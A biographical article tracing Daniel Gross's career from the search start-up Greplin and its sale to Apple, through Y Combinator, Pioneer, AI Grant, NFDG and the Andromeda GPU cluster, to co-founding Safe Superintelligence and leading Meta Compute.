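# Daniel Gross: his career from Greplin and Apple to Safe Superintelligence and Meta

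## Greplin, Cue and Apple, 2010 to 2017

Daniel Gross, born in Jerusalem in 1991, is an Israeli-American entrepreneur and investor. Since January 2026 he has helped lead Meta Compute, the initiative through which Meta, the parent company of Facebook, plans, finances and builds its computing capacity for AI. Before that he sold a search start-up to Apple, worked there for three years, funded other people's companies and co-founded an AI laboratory. His main posts, in order:

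- 2010: enters Y Combinator, a Californian programme for start-ups, and builds the search engine Greplin
- 2012: relaunches Greplin as Cue, a personal assistant app
- 2013: sells Cue to Apple and takes a job there
- 2017: returns to Y Combinator as a partner
- 2018: founds Pioneer, which looks for talented people online and funds them
- From 2021: invests heavily in AI with Nat Friedman, later through their partnership NFDG
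- 2024: co-founds Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy
- 2025: leaves SSI for Meta
- 2026: begins helping to lead Meta Compute

Y Combinator is an accelerator, a programme that gives new companies advice, contacts and a little money in return for shares. Machine learning means building software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. Superintelligence, the stated aim of SSI, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Compute is the computing capacity (chips, data centres and power) that companies use to train and run AI models.

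### Getting into Y Combinator

After high school Gross attended an Israeli pre-military academy at Eli. He recalled in We Blog the World's *Greplin’s Daniel Gross* that he was about to enlist when Y Combinator accepted him, and that he flew to California not knowing what to expect.

Published accounts differ on how he came to apply. According to The Times of Israel's *Apple pays $40m. for Israeli 21-year-old’s app*, he became enthusiastic about start-ups on a pre-army trip to San Francisco and joined the programme from there. In The Next Web's *Greplin Founder Daniel Gross on his amazing story behind building the company* (2011), Gross said he applied first and then flew out for the interview, hoping at most for a paid weekend in the city. His account is probably more reliable, since it is first-hand and more than two years older.

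At their Y Combinator interview, Gross and a friend from high school proposed a marketplace like eBay where shoppers could see who was bidding and who had got a good deal. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, disliked the idea, but he called the pair back and offered them a place on condition that they build something else. Gross was 18 and believed he was the youngest founder the programme had taken. He said in The Jerusalem Post's *Web searching gets personal for Israeli teen* that the programme usually invested $12,000 to $20,000, to cover a three-month course in running a company.

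The two spent most of the three months trying several online shopping products, none of which lasted, including a tool for people who wanted to open their own web store. Gross told The Next Web that he had never run a store or wanted one, so he was making decisions about the product with no information. His friend tired of the cycle and left. Working alone, Gross wrote a browser extension that took the commission retailers such as Amazon pay for referring a buyer and passed it to a charity of the user's choice. The extension found users and made money, but 48 hours before Demo Day, when the start-ups present to investors, Amazon changed its terms to forbid giving such commissions to charity.

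Gross took several other ideas to Graham, who told him to pick the one he would use himself that day. He chose personal search and built a half-broken prototype in the two days he had left. Adam Goldstein, a founder of the travel site Hipmunk, came up with the name Greplin, which combines "grep", a programmers' term for searching text, and "zeppelin", for the cloud.

The response at Demo Day in March 2010 was, by his own account, lukewarm at best. He spent the next two months coding at night and meeting investors by day, and sometimes built what they had asked for before a second meeting. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company with an investment arm in California, was the first to back him. He had $300 left in his bank account the day he closed that first round. He had planned to return to Israel within months, but he told The Jerusalem Post that he felt he could not back out once other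 people's money was in the company.

He still needed an engineer better than himself. Harj Taggar, a Y Combinator partner, introduced him to Robby Walker, who worked at Google, which had bought Walker's previous start-up. Walker had started college at nine and had a doctorate by about 20. He quit Google to join Gross in the second half of 2010. Press reports from the company's lifetime name Gross and Walker as its founders, but at least one later account adds Shai Magzimof. Gross did not name the departed school friend in his 2011 interview, so it is unclear whether Magzimof is that friend.

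### How Greplin worked

Gross liked to explain the problem with the example of someone on the way to a party who needs the address, which could be in an email, a Facebook event or a calendar entry. In 1999, searching their own computer would have shown whether they had it. By 2010, a handful of web companies held much of that material, each with its own search box, and web search engines could not search the private parts of it. Gross told The Jerusalem Post that he was building a Google "but for your things".

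Users began by linking their accounts to Greplin. If they chose Gmail, for example, their browser took them to Google, which asked whether Greplin could read the account's contents. Greplin used OAuth, a standard that lets one service give another access without sharing the user's password (Facebook had its own equivalent). A thief who broke into Greplin would therefore have found no passwords to other sites. But the search consultant Avi Rappoport pointed out in Information Today's *Greplin Lets You Find Your Stuff in the Cloud* (2011) that the thief might have found everything Greplin had indexed.

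Greplin then copied data from each linked account and built a searchable list of which words occurred in which items. Gross compared this list to the index at the back of a book. The search engine was an adapted version of Lucene, a free search library that LinkedIn and Netflix also used. New material usually became searchable within about 20 minutes.

Personal search is easier to spread across servers than web search, because each user searches only their own material. Greplin could put each new group of users on a new server. Web search engines cannot divide the work so simply, because they judge relevance partly by how often words occur across the whole collection. Personal material is harder to collect, however. Web search engines find pages by following links, but a person's emails and calendar entries do not link to one another, so Greplin had to collect them service by service.

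Then a single query searched all of it. Results appeared after a couple of letters, in under a second, and changed as the user typed. The engine matched the beginnings of words, so "lib" found "library" and "Libya" but not "alibi". It sorted the results into messages, people, events, files and streams of posts. Information Today's reviewer was impressed by the speed but found the mixture disconcerting. One test search returned a years-old school fundraiser, a business contract and the previous day's weather, and nothing marked which items were private.

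A free account covered Twitter, Facebook, Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, Dropbox and LinkedIn, with 200 megabytes of index space, which an archive of mailing lists could quickly fill. Subscribers got 500 megabytes for $5 a month or two gigabytes for $15, along with further sources such as Evernote, Yammer and the business versions of Google's services. Gross said he chose the paid sources based on whether business users would want them and how much they cost to index. By November 2011, users could also unlock the bookmarking site Delicious by tweeting about Greplin, according to *Tool of the week* (2011), a recommendation for journalists. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, recalled in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* that Greplin was one of Stripe's first customers.

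Greplin released a public version in November 2010, but it drew so many people that it crashed, and the company rebuilt it before the full launch in February 2011. That month it also announced $4 million from Sequoia Capital, an early investor in Google and Apple. Gross raised this money in three weeks, after taking two months to raise his first half million dollars. He wanted it for servers and for engineers who would not join a company with only a few hundred thousand dollars in the bank. He also wanted Sequoia's contacts, because Greplin made an unusually large number of requests to other companies' systems and had to stay on good terms with those companies.

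That dependence was a weakness. Rappoport also thought the service was too easy to copy, because anyone could assemble the same parts, and expected Google, Microsoft or Apple to try. Facebook might also refuse access to a strong competitor. Andre Oboler, a social media researcher whom The Jerusalem Post interviewed, saw the company's independence as its advantage, because people who already distrusted the large platforms might prefer to let an outsider combine their data. Both were guessing about a company with four staff, though Google later built a rival to what Greplin became.

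### From search to a personal assistant

In March 2011 Gross was still turning down requests for anything other than search. Users had asked for ways to browse their data or keep a journal of it, but he thought this would overload a product that was already hard to build. He and Walker later added something similar. On 19 June 2012 AppAdvice's *Greplin App Gets New Name, Now Called Cue* (2012) reported the app's new name and its new main feature, "an intelligent snapshot of your day".

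Greplin showed information only when the user searched for it. Cue kept the search box but also used the same linked accounts to work out what the user would need next, and laid it out by day. It showed a calendar appointment together with its location and the contact details of the people involved, drawn from wherever they were stored. BetaKit's *Cue Debuts Update to Smart Personal Assistant iPhone App* describes a later update that added automatic tracking of parcels and party invitations.

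In 7x7's *Drowning in data overload*, Walker justified the change by the amount of information people receive. He and Gross had sampled the digital information reaching an average person and put the total at 63,000 words a day. Walker himself received twelve times as much. A search engine is of limited help to someone who does not know what has arrived. Other developers were moving in the same direction. MIT Technology Review's *With Personal Data, Predictive Apps Stay a Step Ahead* (2013) described a new type of app that used machine learning to offer information before users asked for it, such as a boarding pass when they arrived at the airport. Google's version, Google Now, came with Android phones.

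Vator's *Apple snaps up personal assistant app Cue* (2013) counted $4.72 million in funding for Cue from Sequoia and a group of smaller investors, which fits the $4 million round plus the roughly $700,000 that individual backers had put in earlier. Index Ventures, a venture capital firm, invested a further $10 million in 2012. Cue did not publicise that round at the time, and Vator learned of it from the news site AppleInsider.

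### Apple buys Cue and closes it

Cue stopped working without warning at the start of October 2013. The Cue team announced on its home page that the service was no longer available, that it had permanently deleted users' data, and that paying customers could get refunds. The notice, which The Next Web's *Intelligent personal assistant app Cue, formerly known as social search startup Greplin* (2013) reproduced in full, did not mention Apple. Within days, Apple confirmed the purchase with its usual statement, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Acquires Personal Assistant App Cue* (2013), that it buys smaller companies "from time to time" and generally does not discuss why.

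Apple did not disclose the price either, and press estimates varied. AppleInsider's headline was *Apple acquires personal assistant app Cue for at least $35M*. TechRadar's *Apple takes a Cue from Google Now with its latest buy* attributed a range of $35 million to $45 million to AppleInsider's tipster and $50 million to $60 million to TechCrunch, where Alexia Tsotsis's headline said only "over $40M". MacRumors gave $40 million to $60 million, and The Times of Israel estimated $40 million. In 2017 the podcast notes for Recode's *Daniel Gross, partner, Y Combinator* still gave $35 million. Investors had put in about $14.7 million, so these reports imply a sale price of about 2.4 to 4 times the money raised. That is a respectable result for a company that had been open to the public for under three years, though not a huge one for venture capital.

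Commentators mostly assumed that Apple wanted a rival to Google Now. The Times of Israel noted that that autumn's iPhone software already included a daily summary but that, unlike Cue, it did not draw on email. The paper also reported that all of Cue's several dozen employees were moving to Apple.

Cue's technology is hard to trace after the purchase. Recode's notes describe Cue as "integrated into iOS", the iPhone's operating system. 9to5Mac's *Cue co-founder leaving Apple to become partner at venture capital firm*, published as Gross left in January 2017, attributes some AI features of Apple's phone and computer software to the purchase, but only "in part". Neither account names a feature, and the daily summary cannot have come from the purchase if it was on iPhones before the deal.

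### What Gross did at Apple

Descriptions of his job at Apple broadly agree. Gross writes on his website that he ran "AI and search projects at Apple 2013-2017." 9to5Mac says he was a director, and 20VC's podcast page *YC's Daniel Gross on How YC Can Democratise AI* (2017) adds that he focused on machine learning. When Y Combinator hired him, Seibel (2017) wrote in *Welcome Daniel, Nicole, Stephanie, Steven and Tatyana!* that he had led machine-learning efforts across iOS and OS X, the Mac's operating system, for three years. Techsylvania's conference biography, *Daniel Gross*, adds the Apple Watch and says he was leading "several" such efforts at 22.

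Patrick Collison went further when he introduced Gross on stage in 2026, saying that Gross "started the AI team at Apple". Taken literally, this is doubtful, since Apple already owned Siri, its voice assistant, when it bought Cue. Gross may well have started a team that worked on AI, perhaps with the engineers who came over from Cue, but a host's introduction is weak evidence that it was Apple's first or only one. None of the other descriptions credits him with founding Apple's AI work.

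At Apple, he was apparently a director who led several machine-learning and search projects across more than one product. This account rests largely on his own summary and on biographies written by people who were hiring him or giving him a platform. These sources do not name any of the projects, say how many people he managed, or link a released feature to him personally. He left in January 2017 to become a partner at Y Combinator, seven years after Graham had turned down his first idea there.

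## Y Combinator, Pioneer and NFDG: how he chose and funded people

Gross was already investing his own money in start-ups when he returned to Y Combinator. Seibel's announcement listed him as a backer of Cruise, which was developing self-driving cars, the payroll company Gusto and several others. Choosing and advising founders now became his job, first for Y Combinator and then through his own programmes. Most of these gave people little cash, but the computing time they received with it was often worth far more. By 2023 Gross was supplying the computing time himself.

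### The AI track at Y Combinator

Two months into the job, Gross announced in *YC AI* (2017) that the next batch of start-ups would include, as an experiment, a separate group for AI companies. Companies from any industry could apply, as long as the team had enough machine learning experience to build what it proposed.

Members would get office hours with machine-learning engineers, talks by leaders in the field and extra credits for renting GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. If the experiment worked, Gross wanted to add access to private datasets and computing infrastructure. He worried that large companies such as Google and Facebook would otherwise keep AI innovation to themselves.

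He also asked for companies working on the "robot factory" and on job retraining. Robot arms were hard to set up and could not diagnose faults, so people still assembled iPhones by hand. Gross expected machine learning to change that soon, helped by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He wanted job retraining companies because he took seriously the fear that AI would put people out of work.

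Gross did not stay at Y Combinator long, and probably left in late 2018 or soon after. Business Insider's *#66 Daniel Gross* dates his departure to 2018, when he launched Pioneer. But Indie Hackers' *Daniel Gross of Pioneer*, a podcast interview from some time after that launch, still introduced him as a partner and Y Combinator's head of AI. In February 2020, TechCrunch's *Pioneer founder Daniel Gross on bringing remote teams together* called him a "former YC partner".

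### AI Grant, first version

In 2017, while still at Y Combinator, Gross started AI Grant with Nat Friedman, a software entrepreneur who later ran the code-hosting site GitHub. The non-profit funded AI researchers anywhere in the world, and applying took less than an hour. Gross wrote on the website Product Hunt that it had funded 50 researchers by the time Pioneer launched, from high school students in Hawaii to aspiring researchers in Africa.

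Each recipient got $2,500 in cash, $20,000 in Google cloud credits, and credits for data-labeling services. Gross told Indie Hackers that AI Grant was "pretty much the same idea" as Pioneer but with far less software. Pioneer was also meant to motivate people, while AI Grant was only meant to pick them.

### How the Pioneer tournament worked

Pioneer opened on 9 August 2018. In explaining why he started it, Gross said that a hasty application to Y Combinator had changed his life and that too many careers depended on that kind of luck. He wanted software to find talented people wherever they lived. He cited universities such as Harvard and Princeton as a bad example because they relied on a few people to read thousands of applications.

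Entrants to Pioneer described themselves and a project, which could be a company, a piece of research or a work of art. They then had 30 days to collect points, mostly by posting regular progress reports, which other entrants rated. The ratings moved each person up or down global and regional leaderboards.

Experts checked the people near the top. For example, the economist Tyler Cowen reviewed young economists, and Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, reviewed mathematicians. Gross meant to phase the experts out, because he thought that once Pioneer had enough of their verdicts, it could adjust the voting to give similar results without them.

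A second leaderboard ranked people by the quality of the entrants they referred. Gross also advertised on forums about American visas, where ads were cheap because few other advertisers wanted to reach their users.

Entrants judged their rivals, which was an obvious weakness. Pioneer eventually counted more than 60,000 progress reports and 600,000 pieces of feedback, about ten per report, so one hostile rival could not do much damage. A harder problem was that voters saw only what people wrote about their work. Someone good at describing progress could beat someone who had made more, and expert checks would catch this only among the entrants ranked near the top.

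Pioneer named Stripe and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as its funders, and other organisations added to the prizes. By the third tournament, which Gross announced in *Pioneer's Holiday Tournament*, winners got $1,000 in cash, $6,000 in lumens (the cryptocurrency of the Stellar network) and $100,000 in Google Cloud credits. They also got mentoring, a trip to Silicon Valley and the chance of a further $100,000 investment.

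### How Pioneer changed and why it closed

Gross had expected people to play for a month and then leave, but they kept coming back, including some who had already won. Pioneer's *The Road Ahead* quoted entrants who said that having to report every week made them work harder. The company chose these testimonials, so the repeat visits are better evidence that people valued the game. Gross concluded that motivating people mattered more than finding them, and he redesigned Pioneer around that.

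Entrants who fell down Pioneer's leaderboard were often upset. Rather than scrap it, Gross decided that they needed to know why they had fallen, because people don't want to replay a game if they can't work out how to win.

The rest of the model changed too:

| | Who could enter | How Pioneer chose | What winners received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Anyone with a project | Monthly tournament with expert checks | A small grant or investment, credits, a trip to California |
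| From January 2020 | Mainly people building start-ups | At least two weeks of play, then expert review of the top 50 | A one-month remote accelerator, with larger investments for some |
| From April 2023 | Start-up founders, mostly full-time | Written application and interview | A three-month remote accelerator and a month in San Francisco |

Pioneer's investment terms also changed. IncubatorList's *Pioneer*, a directory entry, lists three levels of investment from the middle period: $20,000 for 5% of a company, $100,000 for 5% and $1 million for 10%. The first valued a company at $400,000. Under the last terms, listed in Pioneer's *FAQ*, founders gave up 1% for the programme itself. They could also take $20,000 at a valuation of $2 million or more, in exchange for up to another 1%.

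In July 2020 Pioneer experimented with choosing the problem as well as the people. According to its blog, it offered to invest $20,000 in whoever built the best new terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The contest began with a 48-hour hackathon and lasted four weeks. Most Pioneer entrants still brought their own ideas, and the January 2021 group included companies working on online dental education and AI for farms.

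Pioneer gradually lost much of what had made it unusual. In 2018 Gross had kept the word "company" off the home page so that nobody would rule themselves out, but its final rules required every winner to have an American corporation. Pioneer dropped research and art when it narrowed its scope in 2020, though it hoped to bring them back one day. The tournament ended on 25 April 2023, and Pioneer replaced it with what it called "a simple application". This was much closer to the university admissions Gross had criticised, though each group had only five teams.

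Remote work never fully replaced meeting in person at Pioneer, which kept bringing its winners to California. Gross told TechCrunch that people could build real relationships over group video calls, but that this took much more thought and effort than meeting face to face.

Pioneer kept using software to find people. From 2022 it used machine learning to search the web for promising start-ups, then contacted the founders, some of whom had not yet announced their companies.

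Pioneer appears to have made its last investment in 2024, since its closing statement refers to six years from the launch. It had backed more than 300 founders in over 50 countries and more than 150 companies, together worth over $1 billion. It said it still believed in its ideas but had "decided to stop pursuing this goal", and gave no reason.

Money may have been part of it. If Pioneer owned between 1% and 5% of each company, its holdings would have been worth roughly $10 million to $50 million on paper, and less once later investors had bought new shares. That is not much for six years of work, although the true figure depends on which companies did well. The total is also weak evidence of whether the tournament picked the right people. Testing that would require comparing the winners with entrants who narrowly missed out, and Pioneer did not publish such a comparison.

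### *Talent*

Gross and Cowen's book *Talent* (2022) is largely about how to interview well, whereas Pioneer had tried to replace the interviewer with weeks of observed work. They want candidates to drop their prepared answers and have a real conversation. They suggest asking which browser tabs a candidate has open, because the answer hints at what the person does when nobody is directing them. They look for energy, stamina and a habit of practising, and think many employers overrate intelligence.

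Research on hiring has generally found that structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score them on the same scale, predict job performance better than free conversation. Most of that research concerns ordinary jobs, though, and Cowen and Gross were looking for unusually creative people. Any method for finding such people is hard to test because there are so few of them, their success can take years to show, and interviewers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done.

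### NFDG and the second AI Grant

From 2021, after Friedman left GitHub, he and Gross invested heavily in AI together. At Stripe's 2026 event, Patrick Collison recalled that they put out a call for AI products in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers were making remarkable progress, but hardly anyone was turning it into things people could use.

AI Grant now funded companies instead of researchers, with $250,000 for each. Upstarts Media's *The $1.5B Compute Startup Helping AI's Hottest Companies Find GPUs* puts the money set aside at $10 million, enough for 40 companies. AI Grant's picks included the AI search engine Perplexity, the coding tool Cursor, the note-taking app Granola, the video generator Pika and Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents. Several of these became well known, probably because the pair chose well and also had a very good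 pool of applicants, since few investors were looking for AI products in 2022.

Gross and Nat Friedman named their partnership, NFDG, after their initials. According to SaaStr's *The Unlikely Journey of One Of Silicon Valley’s Fastest-Growing Debut Venture Funds*, its first fund raised $1.1 billion in 2023. AI Grant's $10 million was less than 1% of that, so it was a cheap way to meet promising founders early.

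Investing.com's *Meta in talks to buy out AI venture fund* (2025) listed Stripe, Perplexity and the chatbot company Character AI among NFDG's holdings. The fund also backed the voice company ElevenLabs and SSI, which Gross had co-founded. A source quoted in Huang and Weinberg's *Meta in Talks to Hire AI Investors Friedman and Gross* said the fund was worth billions of dollars on paper by June 2025. Such a figure depends on the prices investors paid in recent funding rounds, and the fund would have had to sell its shares to get the cash.

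### The Andromeda Cluster

In 2023 many AI start-ups had money but could not get chips. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google wanted multi-year contracts. Smaller providers were more flexible, but they sometimes missed their deadlines or served bigger customers first. So in June 2023 Friedman and Gross launched the Andromeda Cluster, a group of 2,512 Nvidia H100 GPUs for the companies they had backed.

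It cost about $100 million, including electricity and cooling, or about $40,000 a chip. At that rate, one $250,000 grant would have paid for about six chips. Six are enough for small experiments, but training a large model can take hundreds at once. A start-up running six chips day and night would need more than three years to do the computing that 512 chips could do in two weeks. It would also have no use for 512 chips for most of the time between training runs.

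Andromeda solved both problems by committing to computing capacity in advance and sharing it among start-ups as they needed it. It leased the capacity from CoreWeave and other providers, so it did not have to run its own data centres or bear the loss as the chips aged. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, clusters run by investors could offer blocks of 512 or about 1,000 GPUs for short periods, for much less than other specialist cloud companies would charge.

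A start-up had to get funding from Friedman and Gross before it could use Andromeda, and many of the early users were AI Grant companies. *Andromeda*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, describes how the sharing worked, based on a user's account. Andromeda used its own software on the leased machines to schedule the companies' jobs, with only light barriers between them. The reviewers inferred that the companies must trust one another.

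The cluster soon sold out, and NFDG's staff started phoning anyone who might have spare GPUs, including telecoms companies and cryptocurrency miners. By autumn a remote team of about four ran the project much like a 1980s Wall Street trading desk, matching bids and offers for computing time. On the Friday before Thanksgiving, Gross rang Wil Moushey, a founder he had once backed whose start-up had recently closed, and asked him to run the project. He wanted an answer by Monday. Moushey took the job, and by early 2024 Andromeda had more than 4,000 GPUs.

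### Chips as bargaining power

Investors who control scarce chips have power over founders who need them. A founder might sell shares more cheaply to get computing time, or turn down an investor who would have been more useful in other ways. Start-ups outside the portfolio could also wait longer for computing time. Other firms saw the advantage. In *Andreessen Horowitz Is Building a Stash of More Than 20,000 GPUs*, Clark described that venture firm's chips as a tool for winning deals.

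Nanos and colleagues took a kinder view, and liked the idea of investors offering start-ups an alternative to the programmes run by Nvidia and large cloud companies. Moushey's experience also weakens the objection a little. He told Upstarts Media that the common belief that there was no spare capacity "was actually wrong". Andromeda added to what AI start-ups could use when it found idle GPUs at a telecoms company. When it leased from CoreWeave, though, it may simply have rented GPUs before other AI companies could.

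The objection still seems right about the original arrangement. Cheap computing, which other founders could not get on the same terms, was a reason to take money from Friedman and Gross. It is unknown how much this affected the price NFDG paid for its shares.

### What was left by 2026

Andromeda continued as a separate company after its founders, Gross and Friedman, left for Meta in 2025 and Meta bought a stake in their fund. It had funding from NFDG and Paradigm, a venture firm best known for investing in cryptocurrency. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that a new investment from Paradigm valued Andromeda at $1.5 billion.

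Andromeda now serves companies outside the NFDG portfolio, and Moushey says that those inside it get no special treatment. This effectively ends the arrangement that drew the old objection. Andromeda's annualized revenue passed $100 million in 2025, about double the year before, and it manages tens of thousands of GPUs at a time. Its *A view from billions of GPU-Hours* describes dozens of clusters across many providers, which the company tests against common standards so that customers know what they are renting.

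Its future depends on having many medium-sized customers. One founder who uses it told Upstarts Media that a start-up that grew big enough might do better with its own GPUs. If only a few giant AI companies survive, they may not need a broker.

NFDG still exists in some form. SaaStr noted in July 2025 that the firm's website had gone down, but in March 2026 Hersh Desai, one of the employees who had phoned around for chips, was leading its investments. It is unclear whether AI Grant still takes new companies. At the Stripe event that spring, Gross said of himself and Friedman, "We used to run a venture firm", and said he had invested in more than a hundred start-ups.

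## Safe Superintelligence and the move to Meta, 2024 to 2026

On 19 June 2024, while he and Friedman were still investing through NFDG, Gross started a company called Safe Superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever, the best known of the three, had been chief scientist at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In November 2023 he had voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left in May 2024. Levy had also worked at OpenAI, as a researcher.

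### A laboratory with nothing to sell

The founders set out their plan in a little over 200 words on Safe Superintelligence's website, under the heading *Superintelligence is within reach*. They would build one product, a safe superintelligence, and work on nothing else. They called SSI a "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning it would aim directly at that goal instead of selling a series of weaker systems along the way. This was a change of direction for Gross, who two years earlier had complained that hardly anyone was turning AI research into products and had paid founders to do it.

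Most AI companies sell each generation of their models and use the income to help pay for the next. They therefore have launch dates, customers and competitors to worry about, and they lose money if they delay a launch to fix a safety problem. SSI would have no launches to delay, and its founders wrote that their business model kept safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

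They also planned to work on safety and capability "in tandem", treating both as engineering problems. They would make the system more capable as fast as they could while keeping safety ahead. This, they wrote, would let them "scale in peace".

The founders did not explain in the statement how anyone would know that safety was ahead, or what the company would do if it fell behind. By giving up products, SSI also gave up a way to learn how its models fail, since companies with millions of users learn a lot about this from them. And a laboratory with no sales has to buy its chips with investors' money. The founders wrote that their investors shared the goal, but investors generally want a return eventually, and SSI would have to keep asking them for more. The plan probably did protect SSI from quarterly sales targets, but it protected the company much less from the race with other laboratories,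 since the founders had promised to go as fast as possible.

### Gross as chief executive

Gross was the chief executive and Sutskever ran the research. SiliconANGLE's *Safe Superintelligence CEO Daniel Gross joins Meta’s new AI lab* (2025) noted that Sutskever would "continue" to oversee the technical teams after Gross left, so he was evidently doing so already. Gross therefore probably handled fundraising, chip supply and much of the hiring, all of which he knew from NFDG. He later wrote only that he had helped get the company off the ground.

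In September 2024, three months after the launch, SSI raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. The investors included Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global, SV Angel and Sequoia, which had backed Greplin 13 years earlier. By March 2025 the reported valuation was $30 billion. According to Globes' *Ilya Sustkever's SSI declines Meta acquisition offer*, the company raised another $2 billion in April at a valuation of $32 billion. That month, SSI also arranged to use Google's AI chips for its research.

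At the time of the second round, SSI had earned nothing and had about 20 employees, so investors were valuing it at roughly $1.6 billion per employee. It gave up only about 6% of its shares for the $2 billion. These remarkable terms are weak evidence of how good Gross was as chief executive, because investors were mainly paying for Sutskever's reputation, and someone less experienced might have raised nearly as much.

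NFDG also held a stake in SSI, which gave Gross a conflict of interest. He had reason to want a high price for new shares as SSI's chief executive and a low one as a partner in the fund. Several large outside investors had their own reasons to check the price, which makes the conflict less worrying. It would be more serious if NFDG had bought its shares on better terms than the other investors, or if Gross had decided for both SSI and the fund. NFDG's terms are not public.

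### Meta's bid and Gross's departure

Meta tried to buy SSI in the first half of 2025. On 20 June, Hemmadi (2025), in *Meta tried to buy Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence, now hiring its CEO*, summarised other news organisations' reports, which cited anonymous sources. According to these reports, Meta had made a takeover bid and had separately tried to recruit Sutskever, who turned down both. Meta was now discussing hiring Gross and Friedman and buying out their fund instead.

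It is less clear how far the bid got. The Verge's *Meta held talks to buy Thinking Machines, Perplexity, and Safe Superintelligence* also cited unnamed sources, who said that none of Meta's talks with the three companies reached a formal offer, partly because of disagreements over price and strategy. In both accounts, Meta first wanted to buy the whole company, and the two are compatible if Meta proposed a deal informally and Sutskever refused before it went further.

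On 28 June, before either company had confirmed the hire, Gurman and Wagner (2025) listed Gross among the people heading to Meta's new AI group. Sutskever announced Gross's departure on 3 July in a message to employees and investors, which he also posted publicly. Sutskever became chief executive, and Levy became president.

Accounts date Gross's exit from SSI to either June or July, probably because some use the day he stopped work and others the day the news became public. SiliconANGLE wrote on 3 July that he had been chief executive "until last week", which puts his departure in late June, about a year after he started.

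The same day, according to SiliconANGLE, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered to buy out some of the limited partners in NFDG's fund, the outside investors who supply the fund's money but do not manage it. Under the reported offer, Meta would acquire up to 49% of the fund's holdings but would not get access to confidential information from the start-ups in its portfolio.

That last condition mattered a great deal to SSI. Sutskever had refused to sell to Meta, but Meta could now acquire an indirect stake in his company by buying into a fund that held shares in it. The same was true of Perplexity, another of the fund's holdings, which Meta had also talked about buying. Under the reported terms, Meta would share in the profits if these companies did well but would learn nothing about their research from the fund. The offer also gave NFDG's investors a chance to sell, which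 many of them presumably wanted because the two people they had backed were about to take demanding jobs elsewhere.

### What the founders said about it

When he left, Gross praised the team that Sutskever and Levy had assembled and wrote, in the post quoted in CTech's *I expect miracles*, "The company's future is very bright, and I expect miracles to follow."

Sutskever thanked Gross for his early contribution and wished him well, but most of his message was about the company's independence. He wrote that SSI was flattered by the companies rumoured to want to buy it but was "focused on seeing our work through". He added that it had the compute and the team it needed, and knew what to do. He was presumably writing partly for staff and investors who might wonder whether losing its chief executive meant that SSI would be sold.

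Neither man explained in these messages why Gross was leaving, and nothing in them suggests a quarrel over safety. Press accounts mostly linked his departure to the failed takeover, saying that Meta turned to Gross once it could not buy the company. That does not explain why he accepted. It probably helped that Friedman, who had worked with him since 2017, was going too. Money may also have played a part. Meta was reportedly offering some AI researchers more than $100 million each, although that figure did not refer to Gross, and the reported offer for the fund was made to its outside investors. He may also have preferred a company that releases products and owns many chips, given how he had spent the previous three years.

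Sutskever still leads SSI, which has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. In July 2026 the company announced a partnership with Nvidia that is meant to increase its compute about tenfold and includes a planned $5 billion investment.

### Half a year in AI products

Gross joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's new division for building AI models and products. Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labeling company Scale AI, led the division. Meta had paid $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale in June, largely to hire him. The Verge had reported in advance that Gross and Friedman would jointly lead work on the Meta AI assistant and report to Wang.

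When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, introduced the division to employees around 30 June, he named Wang, Friedman and a list of researchers from rival laboratories, but not Gross. CTech's *Zuckerberg declares Meta’s superintelligence era but one key figure is missing* presented the omission as striking, since Gross had been one of the first well-known people the press linked to the project. The most likely reason is timing, as Gross had only just stopped working at SSI and Sutskever did not announce his departure until three days later.

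Little is publicly known about his work over the next six months. A Meta organisation chart from early 2026 listed him as vice president of product, which fits the job The Verge had described. But when he got his next post, journalists introduced him as a co-founder of SSI or as one of the two people behind Andromeda, and did not mention anything he had built at Meta. It is hard to know whether he had much influence on the assistant in that time, because large companies seldom say who did what, and six months is a short time to change a product used by so many people.

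### Meta Compute

On 12 January 2026 Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, a plan to build "tens of gigawatts" of computing capacity this decade and hundreds over the longer term. One gigawatt can power hundreds of thousands of homes. Companies now describe data centres by their electrical power because electricity is often harder to obtain than buildings. Gross would lead the effort with Santosh Janardhan, who had worked at Meta since 2009 and already ran its infrastructure.

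Zuckerberg divided the work between them. Janardhan kept the technical side: system design, software, Meta's own chips, programming tools, and the building and running of its data centres and network. Gross got a new group to handle long-range capacity, which meant deciding how many data centres Meta would need and how it could get them. His group also handled partnerships with suppliers, industry analysis, planning and business modelling.

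Meta first has to decide how much computing capacity to build, which means guessing in 2026 how much it will want in 2030. This is difficult because a large data centre takes years to plan, connect to the grid and build, while AI models and the chips that run them change every few months. If the guess is too low, researchers wait for chips while competitors train larger models, and if it is too high, Meta owns expensive equipment that sits idle and loses value.

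The rest of the group's work depends on that estimate. Gross's group has to reserve chips, servers, networking equipment and energy before other companies do, which is the purpose of the supplier partnerships. SiliconANGLE's *Meta Platforms creates new organization to lead its AI infrastructure buildout* (2026) described the aim as securing them in advance instead of struggling to keep up with demand. Industry analysis should help the group anticipate shortages. Business modelling means working out what each investment would cost and earn, and finding arrangements that let Meta afford it.

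The two jobs overlapped most obviously on chips. Janardhan was in charge of the chips Meta designs, and Gross was in charge of relations with the companies that sell it chips. The better Meta's own chips are, the fewer it has to buy, so each man had to take the other's plans into account.

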